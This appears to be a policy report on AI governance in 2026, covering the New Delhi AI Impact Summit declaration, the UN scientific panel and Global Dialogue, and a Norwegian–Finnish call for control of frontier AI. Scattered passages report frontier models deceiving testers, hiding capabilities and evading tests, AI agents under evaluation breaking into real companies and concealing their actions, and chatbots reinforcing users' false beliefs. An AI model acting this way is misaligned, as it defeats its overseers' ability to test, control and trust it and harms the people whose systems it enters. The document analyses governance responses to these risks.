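India has a huge technology workforce but little of the computing power AI needs. Mukesh Ambani, chairman of the conglomerate Reliance Industries, called the cost of computing the central bottleneck to adopting AI (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The government therefore had more to gain from discussing access to chips, data and trained people, and uses of AI in farming, health care and schools, than from discussing restraints on frontier models.

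India also wanted recognition as an AI developer. The government used the summit to launch Indian models, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by IAPS, an American think tank, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi promoted national sovereignty with the slogan "Data belongs to those who generate it". IAPS thinks India aims to build its own AI capability from the ground up. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes a more modest strategy, in which India builds on its existing public digital systems, works across 22 languages, and does not try to make every component itself. The deals at the summit fit Brookings' description better. For instance, the engineering company Larsen & Toubro announced a venture with the American chip designer Nvidia to build what it calls India's largest AI factory. An Indian university lost its place in the exhibition after presenting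 a Chinese robot dog as its own.

Investment was probably India's clearest success. Nolan reports that the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected over $200 billion for AI and other advanced technology within two years. IAPS cites government figures of more than $250 billion in pledges for infrastructure and $20 billion in venture funding. But Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years, and the Adani Group pledged $100 billion by 2035. These two Indian companies could account for most of either total, and much of their money would arrive long after Vaishnaw's two-year period.

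Modi's government also wanted good relations with both Washington and Beijing. India's consul general in Shanghai saw "growing positive momentum" in China's decision to attend, according to NDTV's *China joins India's AI Impact Summit, signalling thaw in tech diplomacy*. But India drew closer to Washington. On 20 February it joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chip supply chains. It also issued a joint statement with the United States rejecting the "paralysis of fear" about AI, as IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics* reported.

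### How the seven themes entered the text

The organisers divided the agenda into seven "chakras", which they translated as pillars, and working groups prepared proposals before the summit. These groups let other countries contribute to the drafting. Singapore, India and Canada co-chaired the group on science, according to MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a factsheet from Singapore's digital ministry. The declaration includes the network of research institutions that came out of that group. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University in Beijing was the Chinese expert in the group on resilience and efficiency. Tsinghua's institute for AI governance, I-AIIG (2026), reports that he made detailed recommendations on the final documents, but does not say whether the drafters accepted them.

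The New Delhi summit provides much better evidence of new entrants' influence than anything from Bletchley. India chose the structure of the whole text, and Singapore can reasonably claim some credit for one of the initiatives.

The official copy in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has a section for each theme.

| Theme | Initiative | Participants' response | How the text labels it |
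|---|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "take note" | "voluntary and non-binding" |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses to copy | "take note" | "voluntary" |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note | "recognize" | "voluntary and non-binding" |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "take note" | "voluntary and collaborative" |
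| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging lessons and practices | "take note" | "voluntary and collaborative" |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook | "take note" | "voluntary" (the principles) |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI and an infrastructure playbook | "recognize" the principles, "take note" of the playbook | "voluntary" (the principles) |

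Governments that "take note" of an initiative do not promise to join or fund it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, although declarations create no legal duties. The drafters probably repeated it to reassure governments that fear a voluntary framework will later become an obligation. The participants' only joint promise of action is that they "will work to foster shared understanding", on the condition that they do so "while respecting national sovereignty".

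India therefore got its priorities into the text but very little else. On computing power, participants "recognize the importance" of making AI resources cheaper and easier to get, but nobody promises any chips, data or money, and a host cannot make the countries that own the chips share them. Nolan adds that the declaration sidesteps how few countries and companies control the computing power and expertise needed for frontier models. The Paris summit had at least produced a foundation, Current AI, with money pledged to it.

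### The passage on secure and trusted AI

Under "Secure and Trusted AI", participants describe "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" as the basis of public trust and economic benefit. They also recognize the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, "appropriate policy frameworks" and a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects". The Trusted AI Commons is meant to collect tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can adapt. It could help a regulator without its own laboratory, but only if someone maintains it, and the text does not assign that job to anyone.

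The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "harm" or "frontier". It does mention "security in AI systems", but that phrase most naturally means protecting the systems themselves, whereas governments at Bletchley worried that people would use AI to carry out attacks.

Some press reports made the passage sound stronger than it is. Swissinfo's *Dozens of countries call for 'safe, reliable and robust AI'*, a translation from French, turned "secure" into "safe". The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported a cautious tone on risks ranging from misinformation to new pathogens, but the declaration mentions neither.

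People at the summit did talk about these dangers. According to IAPS, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that early forms of superintelligence could be a couple of years away. He proposed an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed loss of control and national security "with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks "didn't make it to the official outcome".

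### How many governments endorsed it, and when

Officials had settled the wording before the leaders arrived. The Council of the European Union's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) shows that the EU was preparing for a joint declaration by mid-January. The revised draft of 10 February in the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) matches the final text except for small language corrections. India published the declaration two days after the leaders' meeting of 19 February, so the delay added signatures without changing the substance.

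The published totals differ mainly because countries kept joining.

- **21 February:** 86 countries and two organizations, a total of 88, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The organizations were the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.
- **23 February:** a total of 89, in MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026). The embassy's list has the same total and includes Bangladesh.
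- **24 February:** a total of 91, after Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined too, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). This makes 89 countries and two organizations.

All 27 EU member states endorsed the declaration, as they had in Paris. The number of endorsing countries from outside the EU doubled from 31 to 62. Twelve African states endorsed it, up from seven, although Nigeria and South Africa, which had signed in Paris, did not. South Korea, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Norway all endorsed it. So did Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Cuba and the United States. Governments this hostile to one another could endorse the same text partly because it required so little of them.

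### Why the United States endorsed the declaration

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, led the American delegation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also warned governments against joining international efforts that are "purely symbolic". Within a day or so, the United States was listed as an endorser of a text that many critics would call purely symbolic.

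An obvious explanation is that India offered a weaker text than France had.

| Subject | Paris statement, 2025 | New Delhi Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International governance | A stated priority | No mention |
| United Nations | Support for its scientific panel and global dialogue | No mention |
| Inclusion and sustainability | Both in the title | Neither word; "Welfare for all" and energy efficiency instead |
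| Market power | A wish to avoid "market concentration" | No mention |
| Safety | "Trust and Safety", and risks to information integrity | "Secure, trustworthy and robust AI" |
| Companies' earlier safety promises | Noted | No mention |

Subject matter is a better explanation than legal force for why the United States endorsed the New Delhi text but not the Paris statement, since neither was binding. The New Delhi text omits the language on multilateralism, inclusion and sustainability that reportedly put the Americans off in Paris. MeriTalk, which covers technology in the US government, noted that the text's framing aligns with the Trump administration's positions. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute was more critical, saying that the American endorsement showed the agenda to be "AI-industry approved", according to Dawn.

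It is unclear who removed the governance language. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that Modi had called in Paris for "governance and standards" to manage AI's risks. His government then produced a declaration without the word "governance". It may have dropped the subject to gain US support or because its own priorities had changed, but no public draft is early enough to settle this.

The United States also had commercial reasons to please India, the host. Under secretaries of state and commerce accompanied Kratsios, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He promoted a programme for exporting American chips, models and cloud services. He also announced new financing for developing countries that buy them, and technical volunteers to help those countries use the technology. In effect, he responded to the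 demand for access by offering to sell American technology. "They build it; it's yours," he said of American companies. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, warned the summit about suppliers who could withdraw access at any moment. He argued that governments and hospitals need control of the "turn-on and turn-off button".

Refusing to sign would have embarrassed Modi in the same week that India joined Pax Silica. France had been a less convenient partner because it belongs to the European Union, whose technology laws Vice President JD Vance had criticised in Paris. The wording and the host changed together, so we cannot tell how much each mattered. Washington does not seem to have given an official reason for signing. Brookings suggests that the endorsement may reflect some openness to voluntary cooperation, which is plausible, but one signature on an undemanding text is weak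 evidence.

Britain's endorsement is hard to reconcile with its earlier explanation that the Paris text fell short on global governance and national security, because the New Delhi text has nothing on global governance and only general language on security. This makes it more likely that the American refusal influenced Britain's decision in Paris.

### Why China endorsed it

China had signed the Paris statement, so it did not need a weaker text. It even lost something it wanted, because it supports a central role for the United Nations and the New Delhi text does not mention one.

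IAPS found that China sent a smaller delegation to New Delhi than to Paris and made fewer announcements, and suggests that the Chinese New Year holiday may have been one reason. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, described China as "all but absent", which is a slight exaggeration because Chen Jiachang, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the plenary session on 19 February. According to I-AIIG, he presented President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative and promised support for AI in developing countries.

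China could endorse the declaration with only a small delegation, since a government does not need a large team to accept a finished text. The favourable mention of open-source AI suited China, as a similar one had in Paris, and refusing would have been hard to explain to the developing countries whose support it wants. The declaration also left the meaning of "democratizing AI resources" open, so American officials could read it as a market for American exports and Chinese officials as a promise to poorer countries.

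### What the companies promised

Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February. *The Big Picture*, an analysis by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists seven foreign signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four Indian ones (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket). Nolan describes two voluntary promises.

1. **Usage data.** Companies will analyse how people use their AI systems and publish anonymous, aggregated findings, to help governments understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity.
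2. **Languages and cultures.** Companies will strengthen the testing of their systems in under-represented languages and cultural settings, especially in developing countries.

The usage data could help a labour ministry learn whether accountants or programmers are handing tasks to AI. The ministry can survey employers, but the companies have direct records of what people ask their systems to do. National totals broken down by occupation would help the ministry far more than a few global percentages.

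These promises are much less demanding than those in Seoul, where companies agreed to set limits on severe risk and withhold any model they could not keep within those limits. Under the New Delhi commitments, a company could find that its model performs badly in Bengali and release it anyway. The language testing could still improve safety if it includes dangerous requests. But Nolan describes the aim as making models more reliable and accessible, which a company could pursue without testing for dangerous uses.

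All seven foreign companies had signed in Seoul and published the frameworks they promised there, so their New Delhi commitments added to their earlier ones. The four Indian developers had not signed in Seoul and have accepted none of the duties on severe risk agreed there. Their absence from the Seoul commitments will matter more if their models approach the frontier.

IAPS calls the New Delhi commitments a retreat but concedes that those made in Seoul have had limited practical effect. Still, India had seven of the largest developers present and did not ask the companies that had promised frameworks in Seoul to complete them. According to Perrigo, the official commitments did not overtly mention earlier summits' efforts on AI risks.

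### A trade fair or a wider audience

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" in the report carried by Dawn, and said the most important thing was that there were any at all. It is not certain which commitments he meant, because Dawn applies his words to the governments' declaration, whereas Nolan quotes a similar remark about the companies' promises. Nolan and Swissinfo both report that he hoped binding agreements would follow. The declaration offers no obvious route to them, since it sets no review date and assigns nobody to prepare stronger terms.

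Swiss President Guy Parmelin, whose country will host the next summit, wanted the world to avoid "a monopoly or duopoly" in AI. According to Swissinfo, he said that other countries, including India, South Korea, France and Switzerland, must organise themselves and create global governance. His proposal was far more ambitious than the declaration that all four countries endorsed.

Brookings, whose researchers attended, called the summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Some policymakers told Nolan that it continued a shift from governance to commerce that had begun in Paris. The summit's logistics also drew complaints. Road closures for official motorcades jammed the city, and some delegates could not reach their own panels. Perrigo reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic spoke to a hall more than half empty because the organisers had restricted entry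 at short notice.

S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the technology ministry, defended the large crowds, saying the government had deliberately opened the event to give more people access to leading thinkers in AI. Brookings puts attendance at 300,000, compared with about 100 planned participants at Bletchley. Vaishnaw called the summit a "grand success" and said the world had confidence in India's role in AI.

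Krishnan's defence works well against the view that AI summits should be small and exclusive, but not against Brakel's complaint about what was missing from the results, because the government could have admitted the public and still asked more of the companies. India's own development agenda also had a gap. Its large technology workforce may be especially vulnerable to AI coding tools, but Perrigo found little discussion of this at the summit. The declaration offers those workers voluntary guiding principles on reskilling.

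## The United Nations panel and dialogue, and the Geneva summit planned for 2027

The United Nations runs the only AI talks in which every state has a seat. In August 2025 the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, and the Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can bind a government or a company. On 21 and 22 June 2027, Geneva will also host the next summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park.

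### How the Assembly came to create the two bodies

According to the UN's automatic transcript, *Setting the Scene*, Secretary-General António Guterres recalled on the Dialogue's opening day that he had raised AI in his first address to the General Assembly in 2017, when only two other leaders mentioned it. In 2023 he set up a High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, says the panel came from one of that body's recommendations.

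In September 2024, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on technology that committed them to both the panel and the Dialogue. Derechos Digitales (2026), a digital rights organisation, quotes a paragraph in which the states call for "a balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach" to AI and for the participation of "all stakeholders", which in UN usage includes companies, academics and civil society groups.

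Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the resolution that carried out this promise, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus on 26 August 2025. The UN's summary of the meeting shows that the main blocs had different priorities. The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that spoke jointly with China, had shown "considerable flexibility" but insisted on help with building capacity and a real say in AI governance. The European Union cared most about the panel's scientific independence and participation from outside government. The resolution accommodated both blocs and placed few demands on anyone. The panel may inform policy but not prescribe it, and its work excludes military AI. Participants in the Dialogue discuss cooperation and exchange good practice.

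### The vote on the panel's members

Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that there were more than 2,600 candidates. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's technology office reviewed them, and he recommended 40 to the Assembly. The 40 come from 37 countries, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), and serve in a personal capacity until February 2029.

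On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's account of the meeting. She wanted the organisation to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. But the same administration let the resolution pass by consensus in August 2025, when that argument applied equally. She objected to the panel "as currently constituted", so the choice of members may also have mattered, though the UN's account gives no names.

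Ukraine supported the panel but opposed the expert Russia nominated, saying he managed a leading state-owned bank. America's allies did not adopt its position. Australia, Canada, Israel, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland joined an EU statement welcoming the panel. Britain, speaking separately, urged the panel's members to agree and publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements. Guterres said the panel would let states "engage on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity, Newsday reported.

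### The preliminary report

The panel had less than five months to write its *Preliminary Report*, which covers seven fields, including security, economics, human rights and child safety. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the dilemma the panel put to governments, which need evidence to govern AI well but may miss their chance to prevent harm if they wait until it is conclusive.

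Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel, said that members included a finding in the report only if it had broad scientific consensus. In Geneva she called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The consensus requirement makes the findings more credible, but it also means the report may omit real dangers that scientists do not yet agree on.

According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the findings, AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026) highlights a rise in scores on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, from 19% to 88% in a single year.

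Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, told delegates that frontier models have deceived people in tests, recognised that they were being tested and hidden their capabilities. This is a problem because governments have relied on testing since Bletchley, and a model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test will pass it.

The panel also documented harms that the early summits largely left to other forums. It linked severe mental health incidents, including deaths, to chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs regardless of accuracy, as dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reports. Only about 1,000 of the world's more than 7,000 languages have the foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI systems. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation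 has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". More than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines exist, but hardly anyone tests whether they work, according to *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) from WAM, the Emirati state news agency.

The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Bengio was less restrained in person, telling delegates that he thought the world was on a "seriously dangerous" path. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, doubts that the panel can stay out of politics, because deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is already a political judgement. This is true of any such body, including the UN's climate panel, and is a better argument for publishing the working rules that Britain asked for than for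 dismissing the findings. The UN itself does not review or approve the findings.

### The brief on loss of control

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The panel devoted its first thematic brief to the incident and released it on 21 September, two days before the Security Council met on AI. The incident was not among the planned topics that Tanner and colleagues had listed a month earlier, which were the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The panel can evidently respond to an event within weeks, which an annual summit cannot do.

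In the brief, loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had warned that this could happen if a system had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal and an environment that allowed it to. Bengio said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory", according to a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Although the agents were undergoing an evaluation, they broke into a real company.

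The panel draws two lessons from the incident. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, a problem they know how to fix. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and hide what they have done. If so, better security will help for a while, but a more capable agent may understand the safeguards and plan around them.

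The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. It also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", because a failure in one company could spread across borders. At the UN, the phrase normally refers to threats that states should meet together, so applying it to AI safety gives governments without a frontier developer a reason to demand information about incidents in countries that have one.

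### The first Dialogue in Geneva

El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. These figures may include people who registered but did not come, since a UN official announced similar numbers on the first morning and said the 4,000 were registrations.

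In the plenary, most speakers had three minutes, while heads of state and speakers for groups had five. Microphones switched off automatically at the limit, and the foreign minister of the Republic of Congo was cut off mid-sentence while speaking about forming a global consensus. Three-minute speeches from all 163 delegations would have taken more than eight hours.

| Speaker | Main positions |
|---|---|
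| Group of 77 and China (represented by Uruguay) | AI is "first and foremost a development issue"; permanent capacity-building and voluntary ways to finance it |
| Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building (represented by Zambia) | Technology transfer, open models, shared safety-testing data, and no unilateral economic measures that breach international law |
| China | The UN as the main channel for AI governance; an equal right to develop AI; open-source models |
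| European Union | A credible, independent scientific baseline and no race to the bottom |
| United States | Adoption of AI, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty |

The United States took part at working level. Its speaker was Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, while several small states sent their president or prime minister. The United States had called the Dialogue an overreach only five months earlier, but attending had few drawbacks and let it put its view on the record.

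China's minister of industry promised to use the Group of Friends to help developing countries build AI, and praised Chinese open models such as DeepSeek for making AI cheaper to adopt. The African ambassador who spoke for the Group objected to unilateral economic measures without naming a country. The objection most likely refers to American controls on chip exports, which are one of China's main complaints.

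Developing countries differed on whether to put growth before restraint. Eswatini's prime minister said that voluntary principles "are not enough" and asked for rules that others can audit. Cambodia's minister wanted governance to enable AI's potential, "not constrain it". Omar Al Olama, the Emirati minister for AI, said institutions like the UN should be "custodians" of where AI takes humanity. He also advertised his country's investments in AI infrastructure in Africa and South America.

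Guterres asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He also proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge, under which companies would not give children access to a system without child-specific testing and independent oversight.

The formal outcome was a summary by the two co-chairs, which no government had to sign. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas of "emerging convergence" that the summary identifies: AI has great promise if people weigh its opportunities against its risks; divides in infrastructure and skills persist; AI's developers and users must respect human rights and protect children; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

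None of the four areas mentions frontier systems or loss of control, although the panel had just presented its evidence on both. Civil society groups had asked for "red lines" in the summary, including bans on biometric mass surveillance and on AI that enhances biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, but none of the four areas contains one. They also lack the sequenced roadmap for turning priorities into action that the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had proposed in January. Tanner and colleagues report that some experts who met at Brookings later in July still saw the Dialogue as the first real opportunity for developing countries to shape global AI governance. Others found the discussion too abstract.

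### What developing countries asked for

Many developing countries wanted computing power and the money to pay for it. Libya's leader said that Africa has fewer than 2% of the world's data centres. Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, said that Latin America and the Caribbean, with more than 660 million people, had attracted 1% of global investment in AI. Guterres promised to send the Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing. He called public spending on AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" compared with the nearly half a trillion dollars of private investment in AI infrastructure in a year.

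Training is cheaper, and UN agencies already offer some. On the second day they launched an expanded UN AI Resource Hub, an online catalogue that countries can search for courses, fellowships and technical help. It lists 623 capacity-building initiatives, only 87 of which involve more than one UN body, according to the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The catalogue has 508 entries for AI tools and 498 for research products, but only 152 for training and reports on results, so a ministry that needs to train inspectors may find more documents than courses.

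Developing countries also wanted a say in standards. Bogantes complained that a few countries design AI and set its standards while others barely have access to imported systems. She wanted national rules to work together without requiring every country to adopt the same laws. Participants in the safety session heard that whoever has the computing power also decides whose benchmarks count (the UN's *Thematic discussion 3*). For instance, a model can pass a standard medical test that leaves out Tigrinya and still confuse antibiotics with insecticides in that language.

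The demand for capacity shows how a bloc can influence a text. Paragraph 4(b) of the 2025 resolution put capacity gaps and high-performance computing on the agenda. In Geneva, Uruguay's speaker argued on behalf of the Group of 77 that the next AI divide would increasingly be about the "capacity to shape technology", and Bogantes said that "access alone is not inclusion". The co-chairs then wrote that AI holds promise provided "that capacity, not access alone, is built".

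The match is close, but the Group of 77 was not solely responsible for it, because the panel's report had already drawn the same distinction. The demand also lost its most expensive part, which was financing. Uruguay had asked for financing to be a component of AI governance, and the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, had called for financing and measurable progress in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026). In their four areas, the co-chairs called "sustained investment" essential but did not say who should pay or how much.

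McNeil thinks the capacity agenda could backfire. Large technology companies would supply much of the money and equipment, so poorer countries could become more dependent on the firms whose power the panel warns about. Lesotho's deputy prime minister suggested a partial solution, relying on open-source software and open models to reduce costs and dependency. A country would still need chips to run them, but it could change suppliers without losing the model.

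### Talks among all states or only a few

Frontier AI poses risks to people in every country, yet 118 countries are outside the main talks on governing it, according to a figure from the UN's safety session. The Dialogue at least gives them a hearing. In the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Egriselda López, the Salvadoran co-chair, described governments "eager to finally have a say". The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* argues that the choice of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs was an effort to shift influence away from the Western countries that usually dominate.

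Universal membership also has practical advantages. A small group is less likely to hear about a mistranslation in Tigrinya, and it may choose its members by capabilities that soon change. Saudi Arabia told the Dialogue that it plans to reach 6 gigawatts of AI capacity within a few years, and Kazakhstan said it wants at least 1 gigawatt. If a few states agree on strict rules, some developers may move their work to countries that had no part in writing them.

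One argument for a small group is that most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so a commitment to delay a dangerous model means little unless at least one of those governments supports it. Officials are also unlikely to discuss a model's weaknesses in front of 3,000 people. The British hosts settled the Bletchley text with 28 countries in weeks, whereas the UN took almost two years to get from the Compact to its first Dialogue, which did not try to produce a negotiated declaration.

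However, a smaller forum would not remove the main obstacle. The US government says it rejects global governance of AI altogether, and it has never limited that objection to large forums. The leaders' group in Seoul was small enough, but it did not include China. The experts at Brookings doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September 2026 without cooperation between the US and China, and a group of ten or 16 governments would have the same problem.

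The Assembly can also decide by majority, which no AI summit has been able to do. In February it appointed the panel over the objection of the United States, the leading AI state. Majority voting is useful for work that does not need American consent, such as assessing evidence, testing models in neglected languages and organising training, but it is of little use for capability thresholds or testing before release, which depend on access to the developers.

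It therefore makes sense to let the states with frontier developers negotiate technical limits, provided they have to explain themselves to everyone else. The government testing institutes could present their results at the Dialogue each year and answer questions from countries that use the models but cannot test them. One of the Brookings experts described a similar role for the UN, as conductor of an orchestra of existing institutions. But the Assembly has so far authorised only one more Dialogue, while the panel's mandate runs until 2029.

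### New York in May 2027 and Geneva in June

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, around the time that governments review the Global Digital Compact, which gives them an opportunity to extend it. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. South Korea also co-hosted the Seoul summit.

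The Geneva AI Summit follows seven weeks later. Albert Rösti, the Swiss environment minister, said at the first Dialogue that AI governance must put people at its centre, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The Swiss government outlined the summit on 12 August, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). One of the summit's aims is a stable process for later talks.

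Such a process would address the lack of continuity between hosts. Switzerland cannot bind the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028, but before June the two governments could agree on the shared agenda and small permanent staff that Velasco and colleagues proposed. UN agencies in Geneva could supply some of that staff. But if Switzerland ties its process closely to the UN, it may lose the American signature that India won. The United States endorsed the New Delhi text, which left out the UN, but not the Paris text, which included it.

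## The Norwegian and Finnish call for control of frontier AI, September 2026

Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at UN headquarters in New York on 21 September 2026 (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). Neither country has a leading AI developer. Twenty-two leaders had signed by the launch, including those of Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States or China. The signatories asked for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution. The Call is not legally binding.

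### The incidents behind the Call

In summer 2026, two leading developers disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into real systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and METR later found that about 700 of them had taken part. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The leaders who signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refer to such events without naming a company. They write that AI systems have recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems".

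The negotiators at Bletchley relied mostly on forecasts, but three years later leaders could cite break-ins that the companies themselves had admitted. Støre told the newspaper VG that he was responding to concerns from people inside AI companies, according to Anews. Guterres had already listed "runaway artificial intelligence" on 16 September as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality (Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026)).

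### What the leaders ask for

The Call is about a page long and makes one demand each of companies, governments and the UN's members.

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
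3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The leaders call for "mandatory" testing, a stronger word than the summit declarations use, but they address the demand to companies. A company can impose a testing requirement on itself and drop it later, as several did with their promises to pause. Only governments can require testing by every company in their jurisdiction. Most of the signatories lead governments that could propose such a law, but they do not promise to do so.

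Testing before deployment would also have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were already being tested, and the people running the test failed to contain them. A rule on when to test models therefore also needs to cover how to isolate them during tests, which the leaders do not mention. Shared incident reports would help more, because other laboratories could check their own test environments for the same weakness.

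Some press reports made the proposed institution sound more powerful than it is. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, described a body that would supervise frontier models and "verify compliance". A fact box in Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, said it would summon states that cross agreed limits. Under the Call, the institution would only "enable" verification, and a crossed threshold would lead to a meeting. That would still be an improvement, because nobody is currently responsible for calling such a meeting.

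The leaders do not say where the thresholds should lie, a question governments left open after Seoul. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call also creates no UN agency or global testing regime.

The leaders also do not ask for a pause. Stubb said people could compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation was the right choice, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). In the Norwegian version of this remark, the third option is to slow development rather than to withdraw. Støre came closer to endorsing a slowdown, saying the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control. He did not say what should happen if they develop faster.

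### Who signed and who stayed away

The published totals count different things on different days.

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | 22 leaders: 20 countries and the European Commission | Signatures on the Finnish president's page |
| 22 September | 21 countries and the European Commission | Signatories, according to Stanciuc |
| 28 October | 31 countries | Countries whose leaders took part in a follow-up meeting, whether or not they had signed |

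Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so the country accounts for two of the 22 names. The European countries at the launch were Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain and Moldova. The other countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. No Latin American leader was on the list.

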